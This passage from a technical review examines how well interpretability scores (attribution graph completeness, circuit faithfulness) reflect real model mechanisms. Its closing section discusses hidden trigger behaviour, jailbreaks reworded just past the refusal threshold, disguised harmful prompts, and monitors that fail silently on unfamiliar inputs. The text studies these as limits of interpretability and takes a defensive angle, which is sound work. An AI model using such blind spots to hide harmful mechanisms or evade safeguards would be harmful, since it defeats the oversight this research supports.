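Zhuo and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. They trained four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, and gave all four the same number of features. The transcoders differed in the rule that decides which features are active:

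- JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, and a penalty during training keeps the number of active features down.
- Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer.
- Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers, so that difficult layers can have more.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects features across a whole batch of tokens during training and switches to fixed thresholds afterward.

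| Rule | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

JumpReLU is the worst at reconstructing the MLP outputs but comes second on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error nodes. Cross-Layer TopK beats it with about 20 percent fewer active features, so better reconstruction evidently helps too.

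The completeness scores differ by only 0.013 from best to worst, although unexplained variance differs by five percentage points. The scores are high even for transcoders that leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. One reason is that unexplained variance counts errors in every direction, while an edge from an error node reflects only the part of the error that the receiving feature responds to.

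A graph that used all the model's own neurons as nodes would have no error nodes and a perfect replacement score, but nobody could read it. Replacement scores from two transcoders are therefore comparable only if both have about the same number of active features.

### Pruning

Even with sparse features, a graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers remove most of it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for, by default, 80 percent of the total. They then prune the edges similarly, with a threshold of 98 percent. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

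When they score a pruned graph, the nodes they removed count as errors. These are the results for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

All four graphs come from the same model, prompt and method. A pass mark of 0.80 would accept the graph with 137 nodes and reject the one produced by the default settings, so the result would depend on how many nodes someone is willing to read. A completeness score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of nodes and whether the score is for the graph before or after pruning.

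### What the errors contain

Ameisen and colleagues think error nodes arise partly because their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Errors also increase on unusual inputs. For example, the graph for one disguised harmful request consisted mostly of error nodes.

The size of the errors varies by layer. When every layer of Qwen3-8B had 10 active features, Zhuo and colleagues found that the transcoders left about 5 to 12 percent of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 percent in the last layer. In the models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the middle layers contain the more abstract features, which take the most work to label. If Qwen3-8B is similar, its transcoders leave the most variance unexplained in the layers that are hardest to understand.

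The errors shrink slowly as dictionaries grow. Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 percent of its value, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9 percent. If the first trend continued, halving the errors would require a dictionary about 75 times as large. Zhuo and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of sizes, so this is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that error nodes will not disappear soon.

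Some of the error may not matter for the model's behavior. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, this replacement alone had a larger reconstruction error than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, than they were with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still substantially higher. The pattern held across several models.

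Adding more terms to the correction further improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to what the model does. A large error node may therefore contain little that matters. The success of the linear map also suggests that much of the error that did affect predictions was a simple function of the remaining neurons.

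The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly on KL divergence from the original model, the same quantity they then measured. They did not correct the transcoders this way, and a transcoder with the same extra training might do better. The result still shows that two replacements can rank differently on reconstruction and on prediction.

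Despite its name, the graph replacement score is a measure of reconstruction. It describes a model with the errors added back, so it can't show how well the features would do by themselves. On 30 prompts, graphs made of neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Gemma Scope, a public set of transcoders, when both had between 10 and 100 active units per token. The corrected neurons did better on KL divergence, so the choice between them and the transcoders depends on which measure is used.

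### Attention patterns

Because the graph treats the attention patterns as given, it can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. The model probably found the right word by looking for the word that followed "Aunt" earlier in the text, but the graph doesn't show this step.

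In another example, the model had to choose among three dates for the end of World War II and correctly answered "B". The graph traces the answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. In separate experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers and influence the choice.

Such omissions don't lower either score. An edge from a "Sally" feature to the output counts as fully explained because it starts at a feature rather than an error node. A graph can therefore score high even when it leaves out the step someone wanted to understand.

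Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a graph could include attention by attributing it to pairs of features. The attention between two positions depends on the product of what each contains, so each pair would have one feature from each position. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and several attention heads may act together, which would make looking at a single head misleading.

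Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied how Qwen3 models complete rhyming couplets. In the larger models, features that signal the approaching end of the second line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. Attention then carries features for the rhyme sound into the second line, where they influence the choice of the last word. The edges of an attribution graph can represent this transfer but not what causes the model to attend to the first line, and the researchers needed additional tests to establish that step.

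### Suppressed features and wrong labels

The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. The model may make up facts about someone because these "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. By default, the graph for a single prompt would not show the suppressed features. They don't affect the scores either, which cover only nodes in the graph.

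A feature counts as explained even if its label is wrong, so correcting the label changes the explanation but neither score. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature against all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They suspect that labels are worse in areas such as refusals, where no such check exists.

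### The diagrams that people read

Instead of the full or pruned graph, most readers see a diagram with a handful of boxes, each of which stands for a group of similar features, such as "Texas" or "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but unremarkable parts, such as features that recognize a prompt as a math problem. Omitting these parts is a reasonable way to make a diagram readable, but a score for the graph then does not apply to the diagram.

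Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used a variant of the scores that does apply to the diagram. This variant counts only grouped features as explained and treats all others as errors. They tested it on a graph of Gemma-2-2B completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An automated method that groups features by their responses to related prompts put 458 features into eight groups, which scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A diagram that people made for the same prompt used 21 features in five groups and scored 0.70 and 0.30.

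In one experiment, the human-made groups changed the model's answer almost as often as the automated ones, although their diagram had a replacement score of 0.30 rather than 0.53. For each of the 49 other states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for that state and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did so for 40 states with the automated groups and 38 with the human-made ones, and never with random features. The comparison is limited, because only the amplified features differed between the two methods, and a state counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked.

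High influence in the graph did not guarantee an effect on the answer. When Birardi and Paulo ignored the groups and chose the most influential features, the swap worked for at most 6 of the 49 states, even though these features had more total influence than the labeled ones.

Hanna and Ameisen found the opposite case, in which features with a small share of the influence had a large effect on the output. They studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because the word after that will be "accountant". Features for the planned word carried little of the influence on the output, but setting them to zero made "an" clearly less likely. Most of the influence probably goes through features that promote both "a" and "an".

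Taking the logit difference between "a" and "an" would remove the influence shared by both tokens, but the graph scores include it. An error node with a small share of the influence could still contain what decides between two answers. Ameisen and colleagues treat the scores as a guide for improving transcoders and identifying prompts that their method handles badly, not as quantities to maximize.

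### Comparing the graph's predictions with the model

Researchers can use an attribution graph to predict what would happen if a feature were stronger or weaker, then test the prediction on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the adjusted replacement model and the original agree when both undergo the same change. The error nodes can't produce this agreement, because they stay constant while everything else changes.

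Researchers first ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later features changed in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order. This is good evidence that influence in the graph reflects real effects in the model, but the correlation ignores whether an effect was positive or negative.

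Some of the agreement may also come from the design of the test. Ameisen and colleagues note that when attention stays fixed, direct effects of one feature on another are almost bound to appear, because the graph's edges come from the same weights that carry the effect in the model. The informative test is whether the graph also predicts the indirect effects that follow.

Their second test covers these by making the same change in the adjusted replacement model and in the original, then comparing how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, though the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the layer and the kind of change. The similarity fell further with each additional layer, and the size of the predicted shift could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect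 that fixing the normalization factors contributes to this, because in the original model these factors would adjust to the change.

With larger dictionaries, the similarity was slightly lower and errors in the size of the shift were worse. But larger dictionaries also produce higher graph completeness and replacement scores, so choosing a transcoder by these scores could mean choosing one that is slightly less mechanistically faithful.

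Experiments on individual graphs were more successful, although they tested less specific predictions. The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9+9. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, whereas the last digit of 6+6 would have given 92. One could predict from the graph that only the last digit would change, but not what the new digit would be.

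In most of these experiments, the researchers changed a whole group of features at once and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. They also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, because setting them to zero had too little effect. These choices make it easier to confirm a graph, and the researchers consider the resulting evidence very coarse.

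Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders more directly by comparing their Jacobians with those of the original MLPs. The Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Paths in an attribution graph enter a feature through its input weights and leave through its output weights, so they depend on the transcoder's Jacobian, not the MLP's. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. A transcoder can thus predict an MLP's outputs fairly well while responding quite differently from the MLP to small changes in input.

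Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely match a single neuron in the MLP. The remaining features alone reached a similarity of only about 0.05. They were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second transcoder with a different random seed. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for less than 14 percent of all feature activations. Graphs of the same prompt from two equally good transcoders could therefore consist largely of different features.

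These results come from per-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined cross-layer transcoders for two small models and found that the more a feature contributed to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not correspond to how the original model works. If the same is true of other models, the cross-layer design raised the replacement score on the telephone prompt from 0.37 to 0.61 partly by introducing shortcuts that the model itself does not take.

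## Whether a high score picks out the right mechanism

An acceptance threshold makes sense only if better explanations tend to get higher scores. To test this, researchers need to compare the score with another measure of quality. Several studies from 2026 do so for circuits, using the circuits' behavior on new prompts, the model's mistakes, and rival circuits for the same task.

### Choosing between circuits of equal size

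Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) asked whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits with the same number of parts. They used four tasks with published circuits, including IOI and docstring, and ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose mechanisms researchers specified in advance.

They gave each circuit two scores, faithfulness and Q. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. Q was the share of answers on 100 other prompts in which the circuit agreed with the full model, even when the model was wrong. For the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years, Q was instead the share of valid completions. To compute Q, they always replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. For faithfulness, they also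 tried replacing them with means and zeros. Faithfulness misranks a pair of circuits if it is higher for the one with the lower Q.

Geng and colleagues first compared circuits they had made by editing the published circuit or known mechanism, without a search algorithm. They replaced between one part and 75 percent of the parts with the same number from outside it. When both tests used activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs of edited circuits on the published tasks and 0.7 to 16.3 percent on InterpBench.

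Zero ablation did much worse. On Greater-Than, it misranked 53.4 percent of pairs, slightly worse than chance, and the circuits it favored had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. On one InterpBench task, it misranked 71.7 percent of the pairs of the known mechanism and an edited version. In these pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

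They then ran four search algorithms 30 times per task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps between a corrupted prompt and the normal one. ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP trains a mask over all of them. The table shows how often faithfulness ranked two circuits from the same algorithm in the wrong order on the four published tasks.

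| Search algorithm | Misranked, activations from other prompts | Average loss in Q, same ablation | Misranked, means | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Logit difference and probability difference gave similar rates to KL divergence. Requiring all three metrics to agree would not be safe either, because all three favored the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on these tasks.

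The rates in the table probably overstate the problem, because most of the losses are small. Q comes from 100 prompts with three replacements each, so on the IOI task a difference of one point means 3 answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues counted any difference beyond rounding error, and chance differences between two sets of 100 prompts could explain many of these misrankings. Larger losses are harder to dismiss, and among the edited circuits for the published tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings with activations from other prompts involved a loss of at least five points.

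Q is also a kind of faithfulness score, since it depends on an ablation. When zero ablation and Q disagree, the ranking depends on the ablation method, but Q isn't necessarily right. On InterpBench, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the known mechanism on nine of the ten tasks and an equal one on the tenth. Each task had 25 to 30 different circuits, all the same size as the known mechanism, so nearly all of them must have differed from it. Choosing the circuit with the highest Q would often mean choosing the wrong mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that Q tests behavior and not mechanism. Their study shows that faithfulness scores can be wrong about how well a circuit reproduces behavior, but it can't show how often they are wrong about mechanisms.

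### Restoring signals from the full model

Geng and colleagues think misranking happens partly because ablation changes the inputs to the circuit's own parts. A circuit can then score well because it still works with the replacement values, even if it is a worse account of what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least 0.5 points. They restored the full model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits and scored both circuits again. They tried up to 50 random choices of connections for each pair, and counted a pair as repaired only if the same choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that faithfulness had misranked with activations from other prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the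 groups of connections was enough, and these were typically the missing inputs to a single component.

The experiment is good evidence that these rankings depend on signals from outside the circuit, sometimes on very few of them. It is weaker evidence about how much misranking this dependence explains in general, because a search with 50 attempts might also overturn many correct rankings. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored activations can also contain information the circuit would never have computed, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

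### The model's mistakes

An average over prompts can hide a circuit's failures on the prompts that the model itself gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore measured agreement separately on two groups of prompts:

- Correct agreement is the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- Error agreement is the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

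These are some of their results with mean ablation. They normalized faithfulness against an ablated baseline, so the IOI circuit's score differs from the 87 percent that Wang and colleagues reported.

| Task and circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
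| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Docstring, published circuit | 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 connections | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so the published circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8 percent of prompts even though it fails to reproduce most of those mistakes. A rule that always picked the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1 percent of prompts and reproduce none of its mistakes. How often the circuit and model agree is therefore a poor test of the circuit when the model is nearly always right.

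On the docstring task, the model is wrong on about a third of prompts, so mistakes affect the average much more. The EAP-IG circuit agrees with the model on 66.9 percent of all prompts and the published circuit on 62.5 percent, although the published circuit has much better faithfulness.

A shortage of mistakes in the data used to find circuits may contribute to the low error agreement, but it can't fully explain it. The model Gemma-2 was wrong on 38.4 percent of the multiple-choice science questions that Zhang and colleagues used to find one set of circuits. A circuit with 1 percent of the connections reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's correct answers but only 54.4 percent of its mistakes.

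Mistakes also tend to be close calls, in which a small difference between circuit and model changes the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close correct answers, several of the gaps on science questions shrank. One circuit in Llama-3.1 reproduced 80.0 percent of the model's correct answers overall but 46.7 percent of the equally close ones, less than the 54.9 percent of mistakes it reproduced. On the IOI task, however, every circuit in their main comparison still reproduced correct answers better than mistakes.

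They also ran an automatic search for what the published IOI circuit was missing, which added 63 combinations of attention head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit agreed with the model on 75.1 percent of the model's 225 mistakes, up from 14.2 percent for the published circuit. Agreement on the prompts the model got right fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions with the same structure matched a median of 29.3 percent of the mistakes and at most 41.3 percent. Biasing the published circuit toward the repeated name matched 20.4 percent.

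Some of the added heads read the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". For the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced these heads' output for the object with their output for "snack". The circuit then produced the correct name in 107 cases. The object apparently influences which name GPT-2 small produces, an effect missing from the usual account of the circuit.

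This case study covers one circuit and a choice between two names, so the same causes may not apply elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues consider error agreement necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit could reproduce a wrong answer through a different mechanism. Error agreement matters most to someone using a circuit to diagnose a failure, because a circuit that gives the right answer where the model fails can't explain that failure.

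### Scores on a single prompt

A circuit's score on one prompt is very little evidence about the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and its ideal value of 1. On one sentence where GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. When they allowed more connections, unfaithfulness rose to around 80.

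A circuit can have perfect faithfulness while omitting half of the mechanism. Suppose four connections contribute +3, −2, +2 and −2 to the model's preference for the right verb, for a total of 1. A circuit with only the first two connections also gives 1, because the other two cancel out. Adding the third connection raises the preference to 3 and makes the faithfulness score much worse. The contributions would differ on other sentences, so such a coincidence is less likely to inflate an average over many sentences.

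The worst scores mostly came from sentences on which the full model had only a weak preference. Wu and colleagues found that the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these sentences, so this is again the problem of small denominators.

Minor connections also explain why circuits of the same size account for a smaller share of a weak preference than of a strong one. When the model's preference is stronger, the most important connections contribute much more, but the minor ones contribute only slightly more. So the minor connections that the circuit omits make up a larger share of the total when the preference is weak.

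Wu and colleagues conclude that variation between prompts is largely harmless, and that an overall score should be more lenient on prompts where the behavior is weak. This is reasonable if the goal is to explain how a model usually succeeds. But models often make mistakes on prompts where their preference is weak, so a lenient score could hide the failures that Zhang and colleagues measured.

### Different circuits for the same task

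Search algorithms also find different circuits when researchers change the prompts, and some of this variation is noise. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set and ran EAP-IG on each. They then modified the algorithm to weight each gradient by how much the activation changed at that step. After the change, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

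Changing the wording had a larger effect on which circuit was found. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentences fell into two groups of templates, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They infer that the model uses different circuits for different wordings. Since nobody can test every wording, they doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task. They saw the same dependence on wording in the sparse models of Gao and colleagues. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

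Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of random words, then the first five words again, and has to predict the word that followed them the first time. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs for each combination gave 75 circuits.

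These circuits differed considerably. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band shared an average of only 38.5 percent of their combined connections, and two circuits for different bands shared 36.6 percent. But the differences between bands had little effect on performance. When the researchers started with the connections that all conditions shared and added those found in only one condition, accuracy in the same model rose by 75.6 percentage points on that condition's own prompts and by 73.3 points on the others.

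Different circuits can score alike because models contain redundant paths. As with the OR gates described earlier, ACDC removes whichever interchangeable connection it tests first, and small changes in the prompts can also alter its later choices. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected a difference between the circuits for the two rules, so the methods can find separate mechanisms.

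Equal accuracy is still weak evidence that two circuits carry out the same computation. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts. Average accuracy in these models ranged from 88 to 96 percent, so the circuits would agree on roughly 79 to 92 percent of prompts even if their failures were unrelated. The circuits apparently succeed for similar reasons but fail on largely different prompts, which average accuracy cannot show. One artificial copying task and a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement can't establish how common such interchangeable circuits are.

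Researchers could test whether the template circuits of Wu and colleagues reflect separate mechanisms by trying each circuit on the other templates, as they did with the frequency bands. When Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to push the model toward plural verbs in another, the model shifted toward singular verbs instead. This single case can't settle the general question, but it is a reason for caution when editing a model using a circuit from a few examples.

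### Comparisons with random circuits

Researchers often compare a circuit with random circuits of equal size to show that its score isn't just a result of keeping enough of the model. Each of the 75 copying circuits scored higher than all 100 of its random counterparts. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six. All 75 passed these two common tests, although at most one per model could be the unique set of connections behind the behavior.

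The random sets of connections were also easy to outperform. The researchers drew the connections from the whole model without requiring them to form a path from input to output, so many of the sets may be unable to carry any information.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two more demanding comparisons. They found circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 percent of components, then kept those that appeared in at least half of the selections. For the first comparison, they ablated a random set with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit but none of its components. For the second, they ablated the circuits of other tasks.

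For most tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating random components. But with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With another search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits contain components that the model needs for many tasks, so ablating them does more damage than ablating random components, even though the circuits don't show how the model does any one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

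Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task than circuits made of whole components. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons. However, the task circuit contained only about 4 percent of the neurons selected for a typical prompt, compared with 89 percent for whole components. Sparse features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. None of these types of unit was therefore both highly specific to a task and stable across prompts.

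The search method also affected which components a circuit included. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23 percent of their combined components, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks shared 56 percent. A circuit can therefore overlap more with a circuit for another task than with one that a different method found for the same task.

These results count against plans to switch off one behavior by ablating whole components, but they don't refute every explanation that includes those components. A model can use the same MLP block for different computations in two tasks, and ablating the block destroys both. Li and Subramani also suggest that models may reuse general operations across tasks, in which case the overlap reflects how the model works rather than a flaw in the search.

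### The case for faithfulness

A circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still lack connections that matter, so overlap is not a better test than faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argued in 2024 that a circuit is worth studying only if it reproduces the model's behavior. On several tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's, although both overlapped heavily with circuits that researchers had found by direct intervention.

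The data from Geng and colleagues also support using faithfulness, averaged over many prompts with a suitable ablation, to separate good circuits from poor ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing among good ones. Across all 14 tasks, it misranked only 3.7 percent of pairs of edited circuits when the ablation used activations from other prompts. Replacing 10 percent of the IOI circuit lowered its average Q from 99 to 87 percent, and replacing 75 percent lowered it to 48 percent. Faithfulness seldom misranked circuits that differed this much, and the IOI pairs it did misrank differed by 2.75 points on average. It did worse on circuits found by search algorithms, many of which were about equally good.

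The variety of circuits is also less troubling if they describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. In the copying task, previous-token heads mark which word came before each position, and induction heads use this to find the earlier match and copy the word that followed it. Both kinds of heads were common in the core that all conditions shared, and in Pythia-1B the core included every head that the researchers labeled an induction head. A claim about these two steps could therefore be correct even though no single list of connections is correct. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, so researchers can repeat the search and keep the connections that recur.

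Agreement at a coarser level is useful only if the description still helps explain how the model does the task. The two copying steps help because they explain why the model predicts one word and not another. A list of MLP blocks that is the same for addition, science questions and name completion doesn't explain how the model does any of these tasks, however consistently the search finds it.

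## Why partial explanations of safety-relevant behavior can mislead

A circuit that fails on rare prompts or close calls can still be a good account of how a model usually does a task. Such failures matter more for safety decisions, which often concern those same cases and sometimes concern whether a mechanism exists at all. Whether a score of 94 or 99 percent is enough therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn, and for some conclusions the score may be nearly irrelevant.

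### Rare triggers

Suppose a model behaves normally on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and does something harmful on the other one, which contains a trigger phrase. An explanation accounts perfectly for the normal behavior but leaves out the mechanism that responds to the trigger. If each prompt scores 1 when the explanation predicts the model's output and 0 when it doesn't, the average is

(999 · 1 + 1 · 0) / 1,000 = 99.9 percent.

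The explanation is wrong about every harmful output and right about all others, so its average score depends only on how common the trigger is in the test set. If half the test prompts contained the trigger, it would score 50 percent.

Researchers might not see the missing 0.1 percent. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing no trigger (0.999 to the power 100), in which case the explanation scores 100 percent. A sample needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one trigger. A model that answers a million prompts a day would receive the trigger about 1,000 times.

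Researchers who know the trigger can score the explanation separately on prompts that contain it, much as Zhang and colleagues did with the model's mistakes. If they don't know the trigger, they can't build that test set, though looking inside the model may still help. Barez and colleagues point to models with hidden deceptive behavior that standard behavioral tests missed but other researchers detected from the activations. But whether an explanation includes such a mechanism barely affects its average score over ordinary prompts.

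### Small margins

An explanation can also score high on the very prompt it gets wrong. Take a constructed case in which a model refuses a request if the contributions to refusal add up to more than zero. The explained inputs contribute +5.0 and −4.6, and an error node contributes −0.6. The explained part adds up to +0.4, so the explanation predicts a refusal. The full sum is −0.2, so the model complies. Yet the share of absolute influence that comes from explained inputs is

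(5.0 + 4.6) / (5.0 + 4.6 + 0.6) = 9.6 / 10.2 = 94 percent.

The error node is small compared with either explained input but larger than the difference between them, and this difference decides the answer. Let A be the total explained influence toward refusal, B the total explained influence against it, and c the explained share of absolute influence. The explained part is certain to give the right answer only if

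|A − B| / (A + B) > (1 − c) / c.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 / 9.6, or 4.2 percent, and the right side is 0.6 / 9.6, or 6.3 percent, so the condition fails. If the explained inputs were instead +50.0 and −49.6, with the same error of −0.6, the explained share would rise to 99.4 percent and the prediction would still be wrong. No threshold below 100 percent on the explained share of absolute influence can rule out such a reversal.

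For a prompt they have traced, researchers can detect the problem by adding up the signed contributions, because the graph contains the exact value of every edge from an error node. The graph scores discard these signs. For a new prompt, or the same prompt after someone edits the model, nobody knows the error's value without running the model, so the explanation alone can't predict the answer when the margin is small.

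Small margins may be especially common in attacks on a model's safeguards. Someone who rewords a harmful request until the model complies will often stop at the first version that works, which may be only just past the point where the model stops refusing.

### Unusual inputs

Attackers also write prompts that look unlike ordinary text, and explanations tend to be worst on these. Ameisen and colleagues examined a model's refusal of a harmful request in disguised wording. Their graph contained active features related to refusal at the start of the response. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features back to their source.

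The graph supports the claim that refusal features were active, but it can't show what the model recognized in the request. The model might have understood the request despite its disguise, or it might have reacted to the odd wording. If it understood the request, it would probably also refuse the same request in a different disguise. If it reacted to the wording, it might refuse harmless text that is worded oddly and comply with a harmful request that looks normal.

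Ameisen and colleagues don't find the failure surprising, because the prompt was far from typical text. They add that even a transcoder that reconstructed its training data perfectly could have learned a different function from the original model's and make large errors on other kinds of input. Good reconstruction of ordinary text therefore provides little assurance that a transcoder will be accurate on attacks.

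This failure was at least visible, since the graph shows the error nodes. Other tools fail without such a warning. Barez and colleagues point out that when a feature stops tracking its concept on unfamiliar inputs, a monitor that relies on it raises no alert. Steering, in which developers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior, also produces no error message when the direction stops working.

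### Presence and absence

The same analysis can lead to the claim that a particular mechanism contributes to a model's refusals, or to the very different claim that the model contains no mechanism for deception.

Researchers can support the first claim by changing the mechanism and checking whether refusals change, with comparable changes to random parts of the model as a control. If refusals change only when the mechanism does, the result stands even if the unexplained rest of the model contains other, perhaps more important, mechanisms, because the claim doesn't exclude them. An explanation that covers 10 percent of the computation can therefore be enough if it includes the mechanism.

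A claim that a model has no harmful mechanism is true only if the unexplained parts of the model are harmless too, and a coverage score measures only how large those parts are. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that covers 30 percent of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit, though there could be one in the other 70 percent.

A simple calculation shows how much a failed search is worth. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism exists, and q the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism exists is

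p · (1 − q) / (1 − p · q).

Here q is the chance that the mechanism lies in the part researchers examined, multiplied by the chance that they would recognize it there. The table starts from an assumed p of 10 percent.

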